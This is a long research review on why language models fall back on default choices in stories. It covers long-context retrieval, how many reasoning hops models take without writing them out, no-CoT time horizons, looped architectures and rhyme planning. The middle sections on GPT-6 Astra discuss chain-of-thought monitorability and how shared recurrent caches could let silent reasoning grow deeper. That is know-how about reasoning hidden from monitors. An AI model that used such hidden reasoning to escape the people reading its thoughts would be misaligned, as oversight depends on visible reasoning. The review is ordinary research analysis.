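Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, extended these tests to texts of up to a million characters and asked models to cite the lines behind their answers. They also measured how much text a search program that ranks lines by similarity to the question would have to return to include everything needed. The amount stayed fairly small when the question named a fish dish directly. When the question used the word "brandade", which adds a hop, the amount grew from 1,900 characters in a 10,000-character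 text to over 202,000 in a text of a million. An extra hop can thus make a fact harder to find in a text of the same length, at least for a search program.

Models did much better in another test, where the facts were easy to find. Each answer depended on two facts placed among sentences that looked nothing like them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length up to a million characters, so having to combine two facts from a very long text is evidently not enough to make these models fail.

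Banerjee and colleagues also wrote the linking fact into the text, so models did not have to recall it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main fact 64.6% of the time but the linking fact only 21.4%. Most models did worse when the linking fact contradicted common knowledge. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 72%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 28% to 8%. This resembles the car wash failure, in that a learned association overrides what the text says.

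A right answer can also come entirely from memory. To allow for this, Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gave five open models the same questions with no evidence, with the evidence alone, and with the evidence inside a long text. The share of the evidence's benefit that survives in the long text is

(*S*_long − *S*_none) / (*S*_alone − *S*_none)

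Two models that both score 0.60 with the long text and 0.90 with the evidence alone can still differ in how much of the evidence's benefit they keep in the long text. A model that scores 0.10 without evidence keeps 63% of the benefit, while one that scores 0.50 without it keeps only 25%. In artificial tests, Xia found that models used the same evidence less well inside a long text than on its own, but the models may have failed either to find the evidence or to use it.

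### Whether distance alone does harm

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked models to recite the evidence word for word, to separate failures to find it from failures to use it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the evidence for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy still fell when the filler text was replaced with blank spaces.

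The researchers then blocked attention to the filler, so the model could use only the evidence and the question, which were still far apart. With 30,000 blocked tokens between them, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%. Accuracy also dropped when the evidence was right next to the question and the spaces came before both, so both distance and length harmed this model's performance.

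Larger models of the time mostly held up better. With 30,000 spaces in between, GPT-4o lost one point on the multiple-choice problems and none on the addition, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost far more on the multiple-choice problems. Du and colleagues link the drop to training, where models learn to handle some positions better than others. They also found a partial remedy: having the model recite the evidence and then answer from the recital alone. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's score from 35.5% to 66.7%.

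Newer models' scores fall less as texts get longer. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They estimated the effect of each source of difficulty while holding the others constant. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of text length lowered scores by 1.7 points. The same move lowered scores by 1.6 points for the number of dependent reasoning steps and by 2.1 for the amount of evidence needed. Greater length lowered scores by 2.0 points when the evidence was scattered and by 1.1 when it was not. It was unclear whether length also had a larger effect on questions with more steps.

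These results are correlations. They also do not measure reasoning steps that models take without writing them out, because the models were told to reason step by step. The number of steps is uncertain too, since the two models that Qin and colleagues used to count them agreed on only 66% of the questions.

A task can become harder without getting longer. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, had models search about 128,000 tokens of random words for a short run of words that met certain conditions. Most models did much worse when asked for every such run instead of any one, even though the text contained only one.

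For current models, distance alone seems to do little harm. It matters more when the deciding fact has no obvious match in the later text, or when the model has to gather several scattered facts. Thirty pages is also short for these models, so length alone probably doesn't explain Vera's tea.

### Where the two views part

The surface-cue view and the limited-computation view both predict poor fit, often with the same wrong answer on every run. The strength of the cue cannot be used to tell the two views apart, because a model that runs out of steps also falls back on the answer the cue suggests.

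If limited computation causes the errors, more unwritten inference steps should mean more errors even when no cue points to the wrong answer. If surface cues cause them, a model can fail after one easy inference and succeed on longer chains without misleading cues. Working out that the car must be at the car wash seems no harder than working out that nobody can carry a sofa home on foot, yet models get the car question wrong much more often, so a shortage of steps is a poor explanation for the difference.

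The views also differ on what happens after the model writes down that the car has to be there. If the problem is limited computation, the model should then recommend driving. If surface cues outweigh that fact, the model may still recommend walking, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

A researcher could test this view by adding a sentence to page one of Vera's story stating that she must not have tea or coffee. The sentence would be as far from the café scene as the mention of her tablets is. If the model then gives her water, its earlier mistake was a failure to infer the restriction from the tablets. If it still gives her tea, but answers correctly when asked whether she may have it, the café is outweighing a fact the model has.

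## How many reasoning steps models can take without writing them down

A shortage of reasoning steps could explain even the choice of tea for Vera if models could take only one step before each word, because reaching water takes two or three. If models can take five or six, a shortage can explain only the choices that depend on long chains of inference.

Early results put the number of unwritten steps closer to one. In 2024, Yang and colleagues gave models prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that the models identified the singer internally, but that the evidence that they then took the second step, identifying the singer's mother, was weaker.

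A model may also answer correctly by associating the song directly with the mother, without taking two hops. Yang and colleagues controlled for such shortcuts in a follow-up. Using invented facts rules them out, but Balesni and colleagues found that models are unusually bad at combining facts they learned in fine-tuning. A fair test needs facts that the model learned in pretraining but that hardly anyone has written down together.

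### Ages at death and chemical elements

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt built such a test. Each question starts from a fact that is a whole number, such as someone's age at death. It then uses that number to identify something else, such as the element with that atomic number or the US state that joined the union in that position. Asking for the state's motto adds a third hop. Web pages rarely connect a composer's age at death with a chemical element, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. Greenblatt also chose the questions so that a model that always defaulted to the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

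The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, meaning text unrelated to the question.

| | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions, even with the aid that helped it most. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, so the ability doesn't always improve with each release.

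The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google offers no way to switch off that model's reasoning. To work around this, Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and marked any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning may still have gone undetected.

Much of the difficulty was recalling the facts. With a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell slightly. Greenblatt also put tables of all the possible facts into the prompt. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and four-hop questions correctly more than 75% of the time. Matching words in a table is easier than understanding a story, but Vera's case is closer to the version with tables, because page one supplies everything except the fact that tea contains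 caffeine.

The models also did better at adding up several unrelated facts than at following the same number of facts in a chain. The limited-computation view predicts this, because a network can look up unrelated facts in the same layers but has to finish each step in a chain before starting the next. But the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

### What happens over the filler

Counting to 300 helps even though the numbers contain no information about the question. The filler gives the network more positions at which to work on the question at the same time. It doesn't extend the longest possible chain of dependent steps, because in an ordinary transformer each number passes through the same layers as any other token. Older models could not use the extra positions, as in the experiment with dots that Li and colleagues cite.

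Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to see what they do with the extra positions that filler tokens provide. One task was to recall a number and add to it, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. With at least 100 filler tokens, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, where each value depends on the one before, its accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences helped less. Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar size, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

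The researchers read the intermediate results with a technique called the logit lens, which converts the internal list at each layer and position into token probabilities, as if it had come from the top layer. For example, when DeepSeek had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the number for tungsten tended to appear at the early filler positions and the number for carbon at later ones. The sum appeared in the top layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got such questions wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing. It had recalled the facts but failed to combine them, which is the kind of failure proposed in the limited-computation view of Vera's tea.

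An intermediate result can be present without having any effect, so Brauer and colleagues also swapped the stored contents of the filler positions between pairs of questions that asked for the same addition to different facts. With 100 dots, the swap raised the other question's answer from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. The model therefore does part of the computation in the filler positions and the rest elsewhere.

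The work a model does over filler looks more like answering immediately than like a chain-of-thought. When DeepSeek wrote out its steps for the equations, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it. Over filler, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. Filler seems to help a model use its existing depth better, without adding to it.

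In these experiments, filler helped only when it came after the question. A story has thousands of tokens between the tablets and the café, but the question of what Vera will drink doesn't arise until she sits down. A model could in principle use those tokens as it uses filler, but only if it starts working out what the tablets imply before that question arises.

### Measuring silent reasoning in minutes

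Few tasks outside such tests have a known number of hops. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and a large team developed a broader measure in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks and prevented the models from writing any reasoning before answering. They also estimated how long a person with pencil, paper and a calculator would need for each question, using human trials for some questions and estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for others.

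A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time under these conditions. To find it, the team fitted a curve to the success rates. If *h* is the horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve, a task that takes a person time *t* has a success rate of

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the result is one half.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Models' horizons had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Horizons for software tasks with written reasoning had doubled about twice as fast, every 182 days. Ward and colleagues attributed the difference to the period after GPT-4, when most of the progress came from reasoning that models wrote out.

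The three-minute horizon measures how long a task takes a person, which doesn't translate directly into a number of reasoning steps. People may spend much of that time on things a network does all at once, such as reading the question or recalling a fact, and some of the benchmarks test knowledge more than reasoning. The horizon is a better guide to how fast models are improving at reasoning without writing than to whether they can make a particular inference. Extrapolating the trend gave a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028.

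### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports its results on 37 of the same benchmarks, without written reasoning. The model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, but the size of the gain varied widely.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (finding the rule behind a visual pattern) | 1% | 55% |
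| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra made no errors on the chains of lookups, which were up to ten hops long. The two models got different instructions for suppressing written reasoning. Astra's were new, and included working in "immediate-recall mode" and giving its answer as the first token. The researcher who ran the tests thought this wording led to more silent reasoning, so the prompt may account for some of the improvement.

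Astra's horizon is hard to estimate because it scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks. A curve fitted to the results puts the horizon at two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks of tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval of eight minutes to an hour. Adding only three hypothetical benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, gave a median of 43 minutes. The researchers' own guess is 15 to 40 minutes. It seems reasonable to assume that Astra would fail at a four-day task without writing anything down, but the estimate depends heavily on how many hypothetical benchmarks they added.

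The two curves give much closer estimates of what Astra can do reliably. Without the hypothetical benchmarks, the steepness *b* is 0.276, so a task has to be about 150 times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. With them, *b* is 0.554, and the task has to be only 12 times shorter. Astra therefore succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about a minute on the first curve and a minute and a half on the second. These figures matter more than the 15 to 40 minutes to a writer who wants a character's choices to fit every time.

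OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, includes a separate measurement. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics and found a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure.

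### Six hops to an element

Subramani had the same suspicion and tested it by writing 24 questions that could not have been in the training data, most of them chains of facts. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one. The most useful questions are four versions of a single chain. To answer the longest version, a model must find Albert Einstein's birth city, the longest river that flows through it, the national capital farthest down that river, the inventor whose name that capital's international airport bears, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. Each shorter version supplies one more of the intermediate answers.

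| The question starts from | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Each model answered the first and last versions 20 times and the other two 50 times. The difference between 62% and 70% could easily be chance, but the rest of the pattern is too strong for that. From the first row to the second, replacing "the birth city of Albert Einstein" with "Ulm" removes one very easy hop, and Astra's accuracy triples. Astra must be able to recall where Einstein was born, so its difficulty with the longest version comes from the number of steps. This is the clearest sign that even a very strong model has a limit on silent hops, though it comes from one question.

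Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. A person who knew all the facts could answer such questions in under two minutes, far less than Astra's estimated horizon. Chaining remembered facts is evidently one of the hardest tasks for a model that can't write down its steps.

According to these results, neither Vera's drink nor her spare key needs more steps than Astra can take. For Sol and most models from 2025, the drink is near the limit if the model has to recall every fact, but well within it if the story supplies most of them. OpenAI has since released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 17 November 2026), so figures from September may no longer describe the company's best model.

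### Running the same layers twice

Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains the design with a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which has 22 layers. After the top layer, the internal lists go back to the bottom and through all 22 again before the model produces a token. The computation is as deep as in a 44-layer network and takes about as much computing, but the model has to store only half as many layers. Another open model, Ouro, runs 48 layers four times.

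OpenAI had not confirmed the report when Raschka wrote in September. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses loops, but points out that a network with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses at three or four loops, assuming that one pass through Astra's layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

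Loops could help with hops even if they added no depth, because a model that has identified John Lennon can use facts about him stored in lower layers on the next loop. Subramani favours this explanation. It is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose small looped networks combined facts that an equally deep ordinary network could not. Raschka describes another experiment that also supports it, in which looping barely changed how many facts a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems.

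Raschka doubts that loops are the main reason for Astra's performance, however, and gives more credit to better training methods and data. OpenAI's own research supports both explanations to some degree. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that both some architectural changes and a lower perplexity in the pretrained model improve reasoning without a chain-of-thought. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average log loss, so a model with lower perplexity is better at predicting text. If lower perplexity is the main cause, models may keep getting better at silent hops through ordinary pretraining, whatever their architecture.

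OpenAI gives a similar explanation, that Astra does better because it is more intelligent. Subramani objects that some specific mechanism must allow the extra hidden steps. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the explanation based on better prediction, but the earlier experiments suggest part of an answer. The models in the back-patching experiment evidently had spare layers they had not been trained to use, so a better-trained model could take more hidden steps with the same number of layers.

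### Whether depth really stayed the same

A more worrying possibility is that Astra's computation is deeper than it sounds. *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes how this could happen. A transformer stores results for each token so that later tokens can attend to them, and in a looped model each pass normally keeps its own store. Some designs save memory by letting later passes overwrite the results of earlier ones. The first pass on a new token can then read what the sixth pass on the previous token produced. This returns information to the bottom of the network without the model writing it out, so the chain of unwritten steps can grow with the length of the text.

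Nothing public shows that Astra works this way. One reader of the post objected that if it did, OpenAI's statements would be close to lies. But the argument does show that a limit on passes per token doesn't necessarily limit the depth of a whole answer, and Pachocki didn't specify which limit he meant.

The post supports this concern with a test of long chains of arithmetic. The prompt gives the values of four variables and a series of instructions that change them, such as subtracting one from another. The model must then give the final value of one variable without writing out any steps. At a 50% success rate, Astra handled chains about four times as long as Sol did and seven times as long as GPT-4 did. Some of this lead came from statistical tricks that let Astra guess the result without doing every step. All the models did worse on new versions of the test that made such tricks harder,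 but Astra still handled chains about three times as long as the next-best model did.

A threefold or fourfold gain with less than twice GPT-4's depth is suspicious only if a model has to take the instructions one at a time. If it combines them in rounds while it reads, as with the handovers of Vera's key, it needs only two more rounds for a chain four times as long. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that for processes with a limited number of possible states, such as a series of swaps, a depth proportional to the logarithm of the text's length is enough. We don't know whether Astra learned to do this, but the result of the arithmetic test alone can be explained without a hidden route back to the bottom layers.

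*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate that a model's no-CoT time horizon doubles when its layer count grows by a factor of 1.3. On that estimate, doubling the number of layers would multiply the horizon by about six, which is close to the gap between GPT-5.5's three minutes and Astra's 19. The match is weak evidence because the estimate comes from comparisons between open models that also differed in other ways, loops may help less than separate layers, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.5's depth. Still, the estimate also makes it less surprising that a modest change in depth could greatly improve silent reasoning.

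### From puzzles to open-ended choices

Every test described so far explicitly asks for one right answer. Astra's 37 benchmarks include mathematics, puzzles, coding and strategy, but no fiction or personal advice. A model that can follow ten lookups on request may still not look up Vera's tablets when a waiter asks for her order. The results show how many steps a model can take, but it may make a default choice because it never started those steps.

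An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would need stories in which the deciding fact is one to six reasoning steps from the choice, and a second version of each story with a small edit that removes the fact. Sol and Astra would continue both versions without written reasoning. If a shortage of steps causes default choices, the fact should stop affecting Sol's choices after two or three steps, and Astra's after about five. If the cause is that neither model searches for a reason against tea, both should often miss the fact even at one step, and Astra's ability to take more steps would make little difference.

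Sol and Astra also differ in their training, so a difference between them might not come from silent steps. Adding filler allows a cleaner comparison, because it changes how much a model can compute without changing its weights. Astra still benefits from filler, with 500 tokens raising its score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. Researchers could insert filler just before Vera orders and see whether she asks for water more often. They would have to check that the filler itself did no harm, since even ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score on one test of strategic reasoning by 14 points.

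The same models could also write stories from a bare request, where no choice depends on a distant fact. If preference training is what narrows the choices, more silent steps should make no difference in these stories, so Astra might give Vera her water and still call the lighthouse keeper Elias.

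## Whether models plan ahead without writing a plan

A model can commit to a default choice several words before the word that shows it. Once it has written that Vera "ordered a cup of", the next word is likely to be "tea" or "coffee", and "water" would be odd. The natural phrase for water is "a glass of", so to write it, the choice of drink has to influence the words before it.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides implicit planning of this kind into two parts. Forward planning means internally representing a later word at an earlier position in the text. Backward planning means using that representation to choose the words in between. If the network represents "water" as Vera sits down, and this later leads it to write "water", it has planned forward. If the same representation also leads it to write "glass" rather than "cup", it has planned backward too.

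### Why decoding a word is not enough

Researchers often look for plans with a probe, a small program that learns to predict something, such as a later word, from the network's internal lists of numbers. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a successful prediction doesn't prove planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict numbers far ahead even though the model only has to add two to the last number. A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses.

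Researchers can test whether a model uses an early representation of a later word by changing that representation at one position, leaving the text alone, and seeing whether the later word changes. If it does, this establishes only forward planning, meaning that the model uses the early representation to produce the later word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from answering "Austin". But it would probably write "is" whatever the capital was, so Austin has not influenced that word.

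Intervening on a model's internal representations can also make it seem to plan more than it does, because researchers may insert a stronger signal than the model would produce by itself. If a later word changes, the representation can affect that word, but it may seldom do so in ordinary writing.

### A rabbit at the line break

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

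The model had already activated candidates for the final word before it began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, writing freely until the last word and only then finding one that rhymed and made sense. To check, they built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Important ones were already active at the line break. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, and these had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

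The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" in the original network. The model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and led up to it differently. The "rabbit" features had also made the word "like" more probable, since a comparison is an easy way to introduce a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened those for "green", at one position at a time, the change had an effect only at the line break.

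The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote an entirely different line, "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The couplet is therefore poor evidence of how often a model plans a line, though it is good evidence that a model can.

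### Preparation and by-products

A network trained to predict the next token can also prepare for later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) proposed two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later position. Training can teach this because later positions attend to earlier ones, so training on an error at a later word also adjusts the earlier computation. In the other explanation, which the researchers call breadcrumbs, the computation that helps with the next word happens to help with later words too.

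To tell these apart, they stopped errors at later positions from adjusting the computation at earlier ones. Under this "myopic" training, each position is trained only to predict its own next token, though later positions can still use the results of its computation.

In an artificial task, a network read random numbers and at some positions had to add up sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers *x*. With ordinary training, it learned to compute each sine as soon as it read the number, even when only one position in a hundred required a sum and about 90% of the sines were never used. Myopically trained networks did little or no better than always answering zero.

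Ordinary text gave a different result. GPT-2 reached a log loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. The share of the benefit of context that survived myopic training was

(5.33 − 3.40) / (5.33 − 3.28) = 0.94

By-products can evidently provide nearly all of the benefit in a model of that size. Pre-caching mattered more as models grew, up to the largest one tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. But the training texts were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect preparation for something many pages later.

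In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for normal training. The gap measures more than planning because, as they explain, myopic training also keeps a network from learning many procedures that need two rounds of attention, such as finding what followed an earlier occurrence of a word.

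They also removed features one at a time from Google's Gemma 2 2B. Features that mainly affected later predictions were less useful for decoding the next few words than features that mainly affected the next token. The information that lets a probe decode a future word may therefore be a by-product of predicting the next token.

Their experiment with the board game Othello is closer to Vera's problem. A network trained to predict legal moves represented squares more accurately when they affected the next move. It still represented the other squares better than chance, partly because later predictions needed them and partly because it uses the same weights at every position. On page one, Vera's caffeine rule is like a square that does not matter yet. A language model may well work out the rule there, but less reliably than something it needs for the next word.

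### "A" or "an"

Some planning covers only one word. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can choose the right article only if it has already selected the noun.

Here "a" is the default choice because it is much more common than "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was right, in over 80% of cases. The models that failed could still work out the later word. In a similar task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote that there "are 1 dog".

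In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. When the researchers switched off features like these, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five in cases that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The same changes had little effect on the output when "a" was correct. Planning matters most when the right choice is the less common one, because a model can produce the common one without planning.

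### Three tests of rhyme planning

A rhyme requires planning over a whole line, and on this three studies of open models from 2026 seem to disagree.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged the models' internal lists of numbers at the end of many first lines and took the difference between the two averages. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single position, a technique called steering. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in nearly all the models. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it.

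To test for backward planning, researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. If the rest of the second line leads up to the rhyme, the model should often choose a word with the same rhyme even when it can't see the first line. Every model did so more often than chance, at similar rates for steered and unsteered lines.

Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but no strong backward planning in couplets, even in Qwen3 14B. When they steered the larger models toward a new rhyme, the models produced it up to about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%. They then removed the last word from both the steered and original lines and had the model complete each one, still with steering. It reached the new rhyme about equally often, so the earlier words in the steered line did not lead to that rhyme any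 better than those in the original.

Their tracing suggests that these models mostly improvise. Near the end of the second line, the model attends back to the end of the first and picks up the sound to match. In a few couplets, the larger models also had features for a specific upcoming word, which could help set up a short phrase ending in that word, such as "in the night".

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the position that controls the rhyme in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They replaced the internal lists at one position with those from a line with a different rhyme, such as one ending in "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line then took the other rhyme.

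| Model | Change at the last word of line one | Change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. In that model, control of the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Attention heads are the parallel attention calculations within a layer, and Ma and Rui traced the shift to five of them. Changing what these heads carried from the last word produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. This was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole list at the best single layer.

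Probes could also decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but changing it there had almost no effect. These models held information about a later word at that position without using it from there. The interventions involved only five pairs of first lines, but the difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance.

### Why the tests disagree

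Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Making the internal list at "wing" resemble the one for "light" is close to changing the word itself. A model that improvises would also produce the new rhyme, because it would use the altered word when it reached the end of the second line. The line break has no sound of its own, so a change there can alter the rhyme only if the network has stored the rhyme at that position and uses it later.

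The studies largely agree on this point. Maar and colleagues also saw a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2.

The teams also differed in how they measured the influence on the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, and the steering with it, before the model filled in the last word, so even a slight hint in the second line could raise the score above chance. That hint could come from meaning rather than a planned sound, because an average over lines that end in words like "light" and "night" may carry some of those words' meaning, and a line about the moon tends to end in "night" anyway. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering during the test, so a strong push towards the new rhyme could hide any effect of the words leading up to it.

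The results for "a" and "an" differ for a similar reason. Steering towards a different noun shifted the article in all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, while most of the Qwen models that Hanna and Ameisen tested often failed to choose "an" without steering. A small model can have a route from the noun to the article but activate the noun too weakly to affect the article.

The tests suggest that these open models usually carry the rhyme sound forward and that it slightly influences their second lines. Few choose a word in advance and build the line around it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit". Larger models did better on most measures of planning, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger than any of these, so the results don't set an upper limit on how well models can plan.

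### How far ahead models plan

A rhyme requires planning only a few words ahead. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for longer plans by probing models as they wrote out their reasoning on 12 kinds of task. One task was to decide whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times in a list. With Qwen3 32B, the probe did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when the probe's accuracy rose from 51% to 94%.

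The probes were also used to predict the words of the reasoning. For a smaller model trained on these tasks, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined for tokens further ahead.

There were exceptions. On questions of common knowledge, the probe found a hint of the answer within the first few tokens, but the hint was less accurate than the model's answer without reasoning. On tasks with a regular structure, the probe could predict the wording further ahead, much as it could with the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6. It could also estimate the length of the reasoning on the digit-counting task, but longer lists simply take longer to count.

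Xu and colleagues did not intervene on the model, and their probe may miss a plan that exists. Counting digits is also a poor proxy for writing a story, because the model cannot know the answer until it has counted, whereas a writer can pick an ending without calculating anything. A model with a short planning horizon in counting might therefore still decide early in a mystery who committed the murder.

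Models also show little sign of planning far ahead in ordinary text. When Ma and Rui trained probes on general text, the probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency. The probes did far better in couplets, where the rhyme also came about eight tokens after the line break. The models seem to have represented a distant word mainly when the form of the text called for it.

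### How a model's own text changes its plan

An early plan may also be a poor guide to later text because the model's own writing changes the context. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, describe this with Bayes' rule. If *I* is the text so far and *s* is a possible response, then

*P*(*s* | *I*) ∝ *P*(*I* | *s*) × *P*(*s*)

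The response depends on the model's prior expectations, meaning what is likely before the prompt is considered, and on how well the response fits the prompt. On this account, because people write prompts in language slightly different from the model's own, the model starts with more uncertainty about what the prompt requires, and its prior expectations count for more. As its own text accumulates, that uncertainty falls and its plan settles. Default choices would then be most likely near the start of a response.

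The researchers tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models guessed the heights of 60 random people in a row. As the list grew, a probe of the model's internal state became better at predicting the number that would appear eight tokens later. By the end, it explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and nearly all of it for Qwen. But the models always chose the most likely next token, so the lists may have become repetitive, and a probe can predict a repetitive list even if the model hasn't planned ahead.

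In the other experiment, the models saw 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had to continue the list. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the random list and 9.4 after a list of 64 numbers it had generated itself. This supports the account, but the full results are mixed. When continuing its own numbers, Llama started clearly closer to the true mean in three of the seven conditions and further away in two. Qwen's starting points did not differ significantly between the two kinds of list.

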